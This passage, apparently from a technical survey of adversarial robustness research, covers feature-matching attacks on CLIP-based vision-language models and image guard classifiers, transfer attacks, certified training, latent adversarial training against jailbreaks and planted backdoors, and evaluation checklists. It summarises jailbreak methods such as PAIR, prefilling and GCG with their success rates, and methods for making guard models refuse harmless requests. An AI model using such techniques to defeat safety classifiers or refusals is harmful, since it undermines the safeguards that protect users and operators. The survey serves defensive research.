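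These targeted attacks used 10,000 steps. With 500 steps and a budget of 2/255, the success rate against the undefended model was only 59.3%, so a short test would have made even ordinary CLIP look partly robust. The untargeted scores also depend on the strength of the attack. At 4/255, OpenFlamingo with FARE had a caption score of 55.6 under an earlier attack and 21.7 on the same images under the stronger sequence of attacks that the team used for its main results.

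### Encoders after FARE

Several later methods try to combine the strengths of TeCoA and FARE. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a TeCoA-type encoder and a FARE-type encoder side by side. On clean images, the first is also trained to match the second's features, and the second to match the first's logits. This keeps their weights close enough to average into a third encoder, which is the one intended for use. Nguyen and colleagues report that it outperforms both of the encoders it was averaged from in classification and vision-language tasks.

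*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tests LLaVA at a larger budget of 8/255. Its encoder's average caption score is 8.0 points higher than TeCoA's and 1.8 higher than FARE's, and its average accuracy on questions is 0.6 points higher than TeCoA's and 1.4 higher than FARE's. These margins imply that FARE leads TeCoA by 6.2 points on captions and trails it by 0.8 on questions, which is similar to the pattern at 4/255. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) limits how far an image's features drift, according to how the original text encoder responds around that image.

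Other defences are not drop-in replacements. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses adversarial training both to train the encoder from the start and to teach LLaVA to follow instructions. It reports that the resulting model withstands targeted attacks at 16/255 and stays competitive with ordinary LLaVA on clean images, where models with TeCoA or FARE encoders lose a lot of accuracy in visual reasoning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) also defends CLIP's text encoder, which TeCoA and FARE leave unchanged.

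### False alarms in content guardrails

Companies often place a guard model in front of a chatbot. It classifies the user's image and text as "safe" or "unsafe" and blocks unsafe requests. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) studies an attacker who wants harmless images to set off the guard. The attacker posts altered photographs online, and when other people use them in ordinary requests, the service refuses those requests. Although the altered images are evasion attacks in form, they harm the service's availability.

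A guard model returns a label, so an attacker who matches features is again trying to get a particular label. But the label also depends on text that someone else will write later, and the attacker controls only the image, so an attack on the label has to guess the text. One such attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision, with full access to its weights and a perturbation budget of 16/255, succeeded 96.5% of the time with the prompts used to build it and 68.7% with new, realistic ones.

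Matching the image features of a single unsafe picture avoids the guessing but did worse, succeeding 59.2% of the time on the new prompts. Shi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The altered image picks up textures, colours and other details specific to that picture, which may not be what the guard associates with unsafe content. Their own attack succeeded 82.8% of the time. It raises the image's similarity to many unsafe pictures at once, giving more weight to the nearest, and adds a loss on the guard's output.

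The full attack differs from the single-guide attack in more than the number of guides, so a test that varies only that number is better evidence for the explanation. When Shi and colleagues ran such a test, success rose from 38% with one guide picture to 82% with 50 and 85% with 100. Sitawarin and Wagner had found something similar when they attacked DkNN, where aiming for many neighbours worked far better than imitating one. Oddly, the new attack with one guide picture did worse than the older single-guide attack, so the choice of picture or some other setting must matter as well.

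The success rate with new prompts was at least 69% on all four guards tested, at either budget. On Llama Guard at 8/255, JPEG compression lowered the success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and simple smoothing lowered it to 61.4%. Shi and colleagues describe their changes as imperceptible even at 16/255, which seems generous, since Schlarmann and colleagues thought an attentive user might notice a change of 4/255.

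### Features that carry over to another network

The attackers in most of these experiments had the target's weights. Without them, an attacker can build the altered image on a substitute network and hope that it also fools the target. A label-targeted attack can't directly raise the logit for a label that the substitute lacks, and an ImageNet classifier has no label for a particular model of aircraft. Its inner layers still respond to wings, edges and textures, though, and the target's layers probably respond to many of the same things. An attacker can therefore choose a photograph of that aircraft as the guide and match the altered image's features to the photograph's on the substitute.

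Face networks are a natural case because the distance between features is meaningful whichever identities each network was trained on. *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (2022) uses this distance as the loss on one ArcFace network and tests the altered faces on three others. Its technique for varying the input raised average success by 12.0 points for impersonation and 7.2 for dodging.

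The measure of distance also affects transfer. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, object to comparing two sets of features position by position. If the guide shows a dog on the right, such a loss pushes the altered image towards dog features on the right, although a dog on the left would get the same label. Suppose one feature has the values 3, 3, 0, 0 across four positions in the altered image and 0, 0, 3, 3 in the guide. The squared distance is 36, but both have a mean of 1.5 and the same variance. One of their attacks matches only each feature's mean and variance. A stronger one compares the features at every pair of positions.

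They transferred images between four ordinary ImageNet networks with a perturbation budget of 0.07, about 18/255. For randomly chosen targets, the highest success rate was 7.36%, from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, compared with 1.96% for position-by-position matching and 3.96% for a label attack. When the target was the class that the network already ranked second, success reached 38.22%. With VGG-19 as the substitute and random targets, the label attack beat every feature attack on all three other networks, though every success rate was below 1.2%.

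All four networks shared ImageNet's labels, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when labels differ. Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) test this in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*. They train a generator on ImageNet to produce a perturbation in one pass from a source image and a guide image. Its main loss is the cosine distance between the two images' features at a middle layer of an ImageNet classifier. They then attack classifiers trained on other datasets, using a guide from a class the generator has never seen.

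| Classifier under attack | Feature-based generator | Two earlier generators |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 5.9–12.8% | 0.5–1.6% |
| Aircraft models | 5.3–21.1% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Car models | 4.8–18.7% | 0.2–0.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15.7–19.3% | 2.0–9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.0–13.1% | 3.6–9.9% |
| STL-10 | 5.8–6.7% | 3.9–10.4% |

The ranges cover different substitutes and, in the first three rows, different targets. With about 200 bird species, an attack that ignored its guide would hit the guide's species about 0.5% of the time, so a rate of 12.8% shows that information about the guide carries over. The last three datasets have ten classes each, so such an attack would score about 10%. The results on CIFAR-10 are close to chance, and those on STL-10 are below it.

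Gonçalves and colleagues got their best results from the network's middle layers. Early layers probably haven't separated objects well enough, while the last layers and the logits are too closely tied to ImageNet's classes. The earlier generators depend on class information from the end of the network or from text. About 30% of their misclassified images were assigned to one of the 200 classes used to train the generators, compared with about 20% for random noise.

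### When a transfer attack fails

A network adversarially trained with an ℓ_∞ budget assigned images from the same generator to the chosen class less than 1% of the time. Adversarial training probably explains much of this, but the low rate alone can't establish that. In Gao and colleagues' tests with random targets, the best attack crafted on ResNet-50 succeeded on only 1.36% of images against Inception-v3, which had no defence.

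A perturbation built on a substitute model follows that model's gradients. If the target's features respond to different pixel changes, the altered image may not fool the target, even though another image within the same budget would. Images altered using one guard model's weights fooled that guard 75.6% to 85.9% of the time, but fooled the other guards only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the guards' different image encoders.

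Attacks can transfer between models that share an encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo have different language models but the same CLIP encoder, and images built against OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's caption score to 25.5. When Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA an encoder trained with FARE at 2/255, images built against ordinary LLaVA at 4/255 did no visible harm, leaving a score of 115.5. Attacking the defended model directly at the same budget reduced the score to 31.0.

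Under a threat model where the attacker has neither the weights nor query access, failed transfer attacks are relevant to the defender's claim. But they cover only the substitute models and losses that someone has tried, and an attacker who learns which public encoder a product uses can use that encoder to craft the next adversarial image.

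## Perturbing hidden activations directly

The attacks described so far change an input, and the network computes features from it. An activation perturbation instead adds a vector δ to a hidden layer's activations, and only the later layers process the result. This makes failures easier to find but harder to interpret, because there may not be any input that produces the altered activations.

### What a larger set of activations can prove

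The network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ(x) is the activation vector at the chosen layer and g is the layers above it. Let S be a set of activation vectors that contains φ(x′) for every allowed input x′. If g gives the correct label for everything in S, then f gives the correct label for every allowed input. But f can be correct on every allowed input even if g is wrong somewhere in S, because S may contain vectors that no allowed input produces.

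Suppose an attacker may change each of two pixels by at most 1. Pixel changes d₁ and d₂ change two features by a₁ = d₁ + d₂ and a₂ = d₁ − d₂. The true class leads the only other class by c − a₁ − a₂, where c is the lead on the unaltered image. Neither feature can change by more than 2, so the square with both a₁ and a₂ between −2 and 2 is a valid S. The lead equals c − 2d₁, so no allowed pixel change can reduce it below c − 2. Within the square, however, it falls to c − 4 at the corner where a₁ = a₂ = 2.

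| Lead on the unaltered image, c | Lowest lead over allowed inputs | Lowest lead in the square | What the square proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | the classifier is robust |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | nothing, though the classifier is robust |
| 1 | −1 | −3 | nothing, and the classifier is not robust |

With c = 3, the only failures are in a corner of the square that the attacker cannot reach. To produce (2, 2), the attacker would have to change the first pixel by 2, twice the budget. Some activation vectors have no corresponding input. If the layer had a third feature that changed by a₃ = d₁, a₃ would always equal half of a₁ + a₂, so no image could produce (2, 2, 0). Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) note in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that real networks also have activation states that no real input can produce.

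The proof also fails if S is too small. With c = 1, changing each feature by at most 0.4 never brings the lead below 0.2, but an allowed change to the first pixel brings it to −1. Resistance to activation perturbations of an arbitrarily chosen size therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to allowed input changes.

Unreachable activations may also explain why the networks in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* were robust to changes in the input but still vulnerable to direct perturbations of their inner layers.

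### Provable training

To prove robustness, a verifier has to compute a set that is guaranteed to contain all the reachable activations. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each activation. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) illustrates it with the network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and so does y.

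Intervals happen to be exact there, but in the two-pixel example they produce the square, which ignores that both features depend on the same pixels. A zonotope keeps this dependence by writing each activation as a linear expression in shared variables. It would give the exact lowest lead, c − 2, and so prove robustness for c = 3. It loses precision only at non-linear steps such as ReLU.

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018) trains networks to minimise the worst loss over a convex set of this kind. It also uses the one-way implication to build a detector that flags any input x′ unless it can prove that the network gives every point within ε of x′ the same label. If x′ is an adversarial version of a natural image that the network classifies correctly, that image lies within ε of x′ and gets a different label, so no such proof exists.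 The detector therefore catches every adversarial example within the budget, but it may also flag harmless inputs.

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) combines a verifier with an attacker in a method called COLT, which works through the network one layer at a time, starting from the input. At each layer, the verifier computes a zonotope that contains all the activations an allowed input could produce. PGD then searches this zonotope for activations that the rest of the network misclassifies, and training adjusts the later layers to correct them while the earlier layers stay fixed. The attacker may use activations that no allowed input could produce, because the verifier can't rule them out and the proof fails if the network misclassifies any point in the zonotope.

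With an ℓ_∞ budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, COLT produced a network with 78.4% accuracy on natural images and 60.5% certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network predicts the correct label under every allowed change. The best concurrent results were 71.5% and 54.0%. Balunovic and Vechev warn that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days.

PGD inside S can only show that a proof will fail. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) reports that damaging activations are easy to find when S is a loose fit, and that training to reduce the loss on them does not ensure a tighter S. Its method therefore also minimises the verifier's upper bound on the loss.

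*TAPS* (2023) uses intervals for the lower layers and PGD for the upper ones, with both parts trained together. Intervals overestimate the worst loss and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS achieved significantly higher certified accuracy than COLT. Mao and colleagues later retrained several such methods with the same architecture and carefully tuned settings. Their CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 include MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted average of the PGD and interval losses.

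| Training method | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |

The zero in the first row means that the verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not complete a proof for any of the first ten. Many of these images may be robust but unproven, like the case c = 3, so the zero doesn't show that every image has an adversarial version within the budget. For MTL-IBP, only about 3% of the test images remain unsettled after both the attacks and the verifier.

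At 8/255, MTL-IBP and PGD training had almost the same accuracy under attack, at 36.02% and 35.93%. But the proofs still came with much lower accuracy on natural images, at 54.28% for MTL-IBP compared with 78.71% for PGD training.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation in ordinary adversarial training from the input to a hidden layer:

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(g(φ(x) + δ), y) ]

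The weights θ include those of both φ and g. The experimenter chooses ε freely, so the method offers no proof about inputs. COLT, by contrast, derives its set of activations from a budget on the input. Casper and colleagues say they want the network to withstand inputs that its developers failed to anticipate, not attackers who can alter activations. They hope that perturbing an inner layer will trigger the failures those inputs would cause, without anyone having to find the inputs.

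They tested this with unfamiliar attacks and with backdoors (which they call trojans) that they had planted. After planting the backdoors, they trained each network further on clean data with latent perturbations, input perturbations or random latent noise. For language models, the "input" perturbations changed the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in the network's first layer, because text can't be changed in small gradient steps.

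They repeated the training with many values of ε and compared the best trade-offs between clean and robust performance. The percentages below show how much more the latent method improved the area under the trade-off curve than adversarial training on inputs or embeddings did.

| Network | Layer perturbed | Unfamiliar attacks | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | after the residual blocks | 68% | 68% for patch triggers, 1.5% for natural ones |
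| DeBERTa-v3-large, detecting text about injuries | 3 of 24 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The image results are much stronger than the language-model results. They cover 18 kinds of attack that were absent from training, and latent training produced all the best trade-offs. On the language model, Llama-2-7B-chat, the team perturbed layer 4 of 32 and got mixed results. The latent method was better at removing backdoors when they trained on one dataset and worse when they trained on another, although the backdoors were the same. In some settings, all three kinds of training made a backdoor harder to remove.

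Casper and colleagues suggest that latent attacks could support stronger assurances because they are a relaxation of attacks on the input. This is true if the permitted activations include everything an input attacker can produce. That condition is hard to meet for jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak can be a long text that barely resembles the plain request, so its activations may be far from those of the request. Better results on jailbreaks are evidence that the training generalises, but they don't provide a guarantee.

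### Perturbations aimed at a chosen output

The latent attack in the formula above is untargeted, because it raises the loss on the desired output without specifying what should replace it. In a language model, most other outputs are harmless nonsense. Suppose a model should begin its answer to a dangerous request with "Sorry". Two perturbations both lower the probability of "Sorry" to 0.01, but the first raises that of "Sure" to 0.98, while the second raises that of "Purple" to 0.98 and leaves "Sure" at 0.01. The untargeted loss is the same for both, −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6. The loss on "Sure" is 0.02 for the first and 4.6 for the second, so an attack that minimises this loss would select the first.

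Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used targeted perturbations of this kind. Each training example consisted of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They used PGD to perturb the activations to make the harmful answer likely, then trained the model's weights to make it refuse despite the perturbation. To defend against jailbreaks, they perturbed the residual stream (the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to) at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate ℓ_2 limit for each layer. They perturbed activations only at the token positions of the request.

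The table gives the success rates of five jailbreak methods against Llama-3-8B-instruct. The last column gives the results when latent attacks and attacks on the word embeddings are added to ordinary refusal training.

| Jailbreak method | Original model | Refusal training | With latent and embedding attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
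| AutoPrompt, a gradient-guided search for text | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG, a later search of the same kind | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The last column doesn't isolate the effect of the latent attacks. On Llama-2-7B-chat, however, the team also tried the embedding attacks alone, and adding latent ones gave the best average robustness. On all but one measure, that model matched or beat one adversarially trained on real text attacks, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. Sheshadri and colleagues still jailbroke their Llama-3 model by hand, with a question presented as history homework.

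They also compared their method with the untargeted version, which was about as good against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. This fits the example above, since an untargeted attack may use its budget to produce nonsense that no jailbreaker would want.

Perturbing activations can help when the input that causes a failure is unknown, as with a backdoor whose trigger the defender doesn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, and trained them to prefer harmless answers without including the triggers in the training. For one model, the average safety score of its answers when the trigger was present rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with ordinary preference training, and to 2.78 when they added targeted latent perturbations. When the trigger was absent, the score was slightly lower with the perturbations (3.92) than with ordinary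 preference training (4.13).

They also used the method to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Retraining on just two examples restored an average of 59.9% of the lost performance, compared with 74.7% for models made to forget without latent attacks.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training only on attacks that aim for a fixed harmful answer exposes the model to a narrow range of failures, while real jailbreaks use role-play, code, other languages and many other methods. Removing the model's internal signal for refusal avoids the need for a fixed target, but the paper argues that this mostly produces direct compliance.

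Their own attack learns several directions v₁, …, v_K at an early layer. Each direction v_k causes an average change c_k at a later layer across a batch of harmful requests, and the attack chooses the directions to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix with columns c₁, …, c_K. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is larger when the changes are large and point in different directions. Two changes of length 3 give a nuclear norm of about 4.2 if they point the same way and 6 if they are at right angles. Averaging over requests also favours directions with consistent effects, because inconsistent changes cancel out.

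This attack combines a feature loss with an activation perturbation, and its loss includes no target output, harmful or otherwise. The model's answers must therefore be checked to see whether the resulting changes are useful for training. Chen and colleagues grouped the answers by meaning and found that their attack produced more varied answers than earlier attacks while remaining effective. They report that training against it substantially improved resistance to jailbreaks in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

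### Why activation budgets are hard to compare

A pixel budget of 8/255 is comparable across networks that take the same images, but an ℓ_2 budget of 6 on activations is not, because its effect depends on the scale of the activations. If all the activations at one layer are multiplied by 10 and the next layer's weights are divided by 10, the network computes the same function, but a perturbation of length 6 at that layer has a tenth of its former effect. The network could therefore look ten times more robust at that layer even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

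Activations can also differ greatly in size between layers of one network. A change of length 6 is large for a vector of length 10 but small for one of length 100. Dividing the length of the change by the typical size of the activations helps, but later layers may be sensitive to changes in some directions and not in others. Casper and colleagues tried a distance measure that accounted for each neuron's range and found no clear difference in the results. They write that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

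Recent work sets the perturbation budget in several ways. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 PGD steps to raise the loss on the harmless answer and lower it on the harmful one, with an ℓ_2 limit of 6.0 at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. Chen and colleagues scale each direction to length 1, multiply it by a strength λ and add it at every position in the text. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds normalised random noise to selected layers for only 20 training steps, then averages the new and original weights.

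These budgets can't be ranked by numerical size. Perturbing four layers also differs from perturbing one, because a change at layer 8 alters what layer 16 receives before the attacker changes it again. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits by trying several values for each experiment. A fairer comparison is to run the same input attacks on each trained model and report how much performance it has lost in ordinary use. Certified accuracy avoids the problem because its budget applies to the input, regardless of how the verifier represents the hidden activations.

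### Style changes decoded into images

Some attacks search among hidden activations but still produce an image. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that alters the style of a photograph, such as its colours and the sharpness of its outlines. An encoder, made from the early layers of the VGG-19 classifier, turns the photograph into a set of channels, each with one activation per position. The attack changes each channel's mean and spread but keeps the pattern of its activations, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. Xu, Tao and colleagues trained the decoder to combine the content of one image with the style of another from the same class.

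For a channel with activations B and mean μ, the new activations are

e^s · (B − μ) + e^m · μ

where the attacker chooses s and m for each channel, and neither may exceed a limit ε in size. With ε = ln 2, which the team used for label-targeted attacks, the attacker can at most double or halve the mean and the spread. For example, activations of 2, 4 and 6 have a mean of 4. Doubling the mean and halving the spread gives 7, 8 and 9, in the same order and still evenly spaced. For untargeted attacks, the limit was ln 1.5.

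The attacker adjusts these numbers to make the target classifier mislabel the decoded image, while a second loss keeps the image's content close to the intended activations. The main loss is an ordinary label loss. The altered features belong to the encoder, which can be a different network from the one under attack. Unlike adding a perturbation directly to a classifier's activations, this method always produces a real image that causes the error when it succeeds, though that image may be far outside any usual pixel budget.

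In one study, 110 people saw an original and an altered image together for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the altered image 41.9% of the time on average, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. The pixel changes were much larger than PGD's, although the distances in feature space were similar. On CIFAR-10, two adversarially trained networks had the following accuracies.

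| Images | Madry and colleagues' network | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77.84% | 84.97% |
| Decoded without a style change | 77.35% | 84.01% |
| PGD | 41.43% | 54.02% |
| Style attack | 7.05% | 8.64% |

The second row shows that decoding alone does almost no harm, so the change of style must cause the errors. Both networks were claimed to be robust only to small changes to pixels, so these results don't refute those claims. They do show that robustness to small pixel changes is little evidence of robustness to other changes that people barely notice. To claim robustness to the style attack, a defender would have to specify the encoder, the decoder and the limit ε, because together they determine which images the attacker can make.

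The style attack also evaded the noise-based detector from *The Odds are Odd*, though it wasn't designed to. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 99.61% of PGD images but only 0.04% of style images. On ImageNet, it flagged 25.30% of style images and 19.20% of natural images.

In a preliminary test, Xu and colleagues used each attack for adversarial training. Training on style changes lowered the style attack's success rate by 27%, and training on PGD lowered PGD's by 55%, but neither gave any protection against the other attack.

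## Designing an evaluation that covers both aims

An evaluator can change losses, layers and guides freely, but the claim under test has to stay fixed. The evaluation therefore starts from the deployed system and the outcome its owner wants to prevent. For a classifier, this is a wrong label, and for a classifier with a detector, it is a wrong label on an input that the detector accepts. For a face matcher, it may be a stranger's photograph that comes within the threshold distance of the owner's. An encoder built for use in other people's systems has no single outcome to prevent, so its designers have to choose a layer, a distance measure and a limit on how far the features may move.

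The claim should also include the rest of the threat model. For a small-image classifier with a detector, the claim might be that no change of ℓ_∞ norm up to 8/255 produces a wrong label that the detector accepts, when the attacker knows the weights and the detector. The detector's threshold would be set to reject 5% of natural images. This claim isn't limited to a particular loss, guide or number of steps. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, so a claim that holds only for short attacks is of little use.

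### Losses that agree with the goal

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a more successful attack. An attack can maximise an inconsistent loss and still fail. They list consistency among the lessons from five of the thirteen defences they attacked. The clearest case is the detectors trained separately for each class, described earlier, because the defenders' loss could rise without any change in the prediction.

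Ordinary cross-entropy is not fully consistent either, because it can be higher when the predicted label is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. The label is right, and the cross-entropy is −log 0.40 ≈ 0.92. If the probabilities were 0.45, 0.55 and 0, the label would be wrong, but the cross-entropy would be only 0.80. The logit margin loss ranks the two cases correctly because it is positive exactly when the label is wrong.

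The distance to a guide's features is a consistent loss for impersonating someone to a face matcher, where the attack succeeds if that distance falls below the threshold, but not for causing a wrong label. In the earlier toy network with a tight budget, the attack that got closest to the guide left the label at "cat", while a label attack with the same budget changed it to "dog". A feature loss can therefore supplement the label losses when testing a classifier, but can't replace them. A label loss likewise can't replace the feature loss when testing a face matcher, because it may move the features in directions that don't affect the match.

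### A hundred images and three attacks

Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks with the same budget on 100 test images. The untargeted attack uses the margin loss, the multi-targeted attack tries every wrong class, and the feature-targeted attack tries several guides. The table groups the images by which attacks produced a wrong label. The numbers are invented.

| Number of images | Untargeted | Multi-targeted | Feature-targeted |
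|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (wrong before any attack) | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 20 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 8 | right | wrong | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | wrong |
| 43 | right | right | right |
| **Accuracy under the attack** | **58%** | **49%** | **63%** |

Only 43 images keep the right label under all three attacks, so the robust accuracy is 43%. The lowest figure in the bottom row is six points higher, because the multi-targeted attack missed two images that the untargeted attack changed and four that only feature matching changed. In symbols, let c(a, x) be 1 if image x keeps its correct label under attack a, and 0 otherwise. Then

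average over x of [ min over a of c(a, x) ] ≤ min over a of [ average over x of c(a, x) ]

The two sides are equal only if one attack succeeds on every image that any other attack succeeds on. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the left-hand side, although they note that the two are often very close in practice. Reporting the left-hand side also avoids a common confusion, in which one defence looks better under one attack and a second defence looks better under another.

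In this example, the feature-targeted attack is the weakest of the three, but dropping it would still have raised the reported robustness from 43% to 47%.

### Adding a detector

The evaluator now adds a detector and sets its threshold on natural images, before running any attack. With a 5% false-positive rate, the detector rejects five of the 100 natural images. If the classifier had labelled four of those five correctly, the system now answers 86 natural images correctly instead of 90, and the report should include this drop. Carlini and colleagues also suggest plotting how accuracy on natural images falls as the threshold gets stricter.

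Only accepted wrong labels now count against the system, including the nine natural mistakes that the detector lets through.

| Attack | Wrong label | Wrong label and accepted | Robust accuracy with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 42 | 12 | 88% |
| Multi-targeted | 51 | 14 | 86% |
| Feature-targeted | 37 | 31 | 69% |
| Any of the three | 57 | 34 | 66% |

The feature-targeted attack produces the fewest wrong labels, but it is the strongest attack once the detector is added. Its guides are natural images that the detector accepts, so most of its wrong labels get past. The two label attacks get 12 and 14 images through, but both counts include the same nine natural mistakes, so together they get at most 12 + 14 − 9 = 17 through. An evaluator who ran only those two would have reported a robust accuracy of at least 83%, which is 17 points too high.

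The two label attacks in this example ignore the detector, so a fair test would add a label attack whose loss includes the detector's score. The test would also check the image at every step of the search, because an early version may pass the detector even when the final one doesn't.

### Signs of a weak attack

An attack's low success rate can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack searched poorly, and several quick tests help tell which. Carlini and colleagues collected many of these tests in a checklist. They warn against following it mechanically, because some useless defences would pass and even Madry and colleagues' adversarial training doesn't satisfy every item.

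- **Larger budgets.** Success must never fall as the budget grows, and with no limit it must reach 100%. A feature-targeted attack with no limit could simply copy the guide, so the feature distance should fall to almost zero.
- **More steps.** Doubling the number of steps should barely change the result. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.
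- **Restarts.** Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starting points are effective.
- **Attacks without gradients.** These should do worse than gradient attacks on nearly every image. If they do better, the defence is probably masking its gradients.
- **An undefended copy.** The same code should easily defeat a similar network without the defence.

A large gap in success rate between attacks that use similar losses is another warning that an attack may be faulty. In their detector paper, Hu and colleagues reported success rates of 8.5% with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss, at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues expected a gap of a few points, so they checked the code and found that its PGD left out the sign function.

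A feature-matching attack may fail with one guide image and succeed with another, so the evaluator should try several guides from several classes and count an image as robust only if the attack fails with all of them. If the defence includes a detector, each guide must pass it, preferably by a wide margin. The evaluator should also try several layers, including any lower ones that the detector uses.

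The evaluator should also record how much of the original feature distance remains after the attack, together with the label.

| Distance remaining | Label | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Small | wrong | the match worked, and the robustness claim fails for this image |
| Small | right | the guide lies near a decision boundary, or the code has a bug |
| Large | wrong | the claim still fails, although the features don't match |
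| Large | right | the search didn't reach the guide, which says little about other errors |

Without this record, the second and fourth rows look the same in a table of success rates. If an attack reaches a ratio of 0.12 on an undefended copy but only 0.90 on the defended network, the defence may have made the features more stable, or it may only have made the gradient below the chosen layer less useful to the attack. A run with a larger budget or a gradient-free search can help distinguish the two.

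### Planting an adversarial example

All these checks rely on indirect signs. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a direct test, in which the evaluator builds a network that certainly has an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it.

The test keeps every layer of the defended network except the last. For one natural image, the evaluator samples some random points well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit, then trains a new linear layer on their features. This layer must give one label to the original image and the inner points, and another to the outer points. If it separates the two groups perfectly, every outer point is an adversarial example by construction. Otherwise, the test skips that image. The evaluator runs the original attack on the altered network, and runs a purely random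 search with about as many queries to see how hard the test is.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original attacks failed it for eleven of them. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two with stronger attacks. Failing the test shows that a defence's evaluation can't distinguish a robust network from a vulnerable one, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak. Passing is a minimum requirement, because the planted example may be easier to find than the natural ones.

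When the defence includes a detector, the detector must also accept the outer points. Feature matching needs a guide, so the test adds reference points outside the budget that have the second label and that the detector accepts. An attack could still pass the test while ignoring the detector if the detector rarely rejects anything in this artificial task. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack has to find a planted example that the detector rejects. An attack that passes both versions must be taking the detector into account.

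### 576 attacks and no winner

Evaluating defences would take less work if one attack were the strongest everywhere. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) looked for such an attack by taking well-known attacks apart and recombining the pieces. They used four losses, three ways of weighting the input's features, three norms, four optimisers, an optional random start, and an optional change of variables that keeps pixels in their valid range. The combinations gave 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

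They ran the attacks on seven datasets, covering images, network intrusions, malware and phishing sites, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. They took the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget, and ranked every attack by the area between its accuracy curve and this lower envelope. None of the 576 attacks matched the envelope at every budget. At each budget the envelope is set by a single attack on the whole test set, so in the example of 100 images it would be 49%, not the joint 43%.

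Attack rankings depended heavily on the setting. Under ℓ_∞ budgets, the attacks that did well on handwritten digits also did well on pictures of clothing, but rankings from CIFAR-10 did not carry over to any other dataset. For one ℓ_2 threat model on the digits, the ten best attacks against the ordinary network had a median rank of 445 against the adversarially trained one. Cross-entropy also beat the untargeted DLR loss in 96% of comparisons on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, compared with about half on ordinary models.

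The familiar attacks were good but rarely the best. On the digits, PGD ranked 49th of 192 ℓ_∞ attacks for the smallest budget needed to push accuracy below 1%. The best attack needed an 8% smaller budget than APGD with DLR, the strongest familiar attack.

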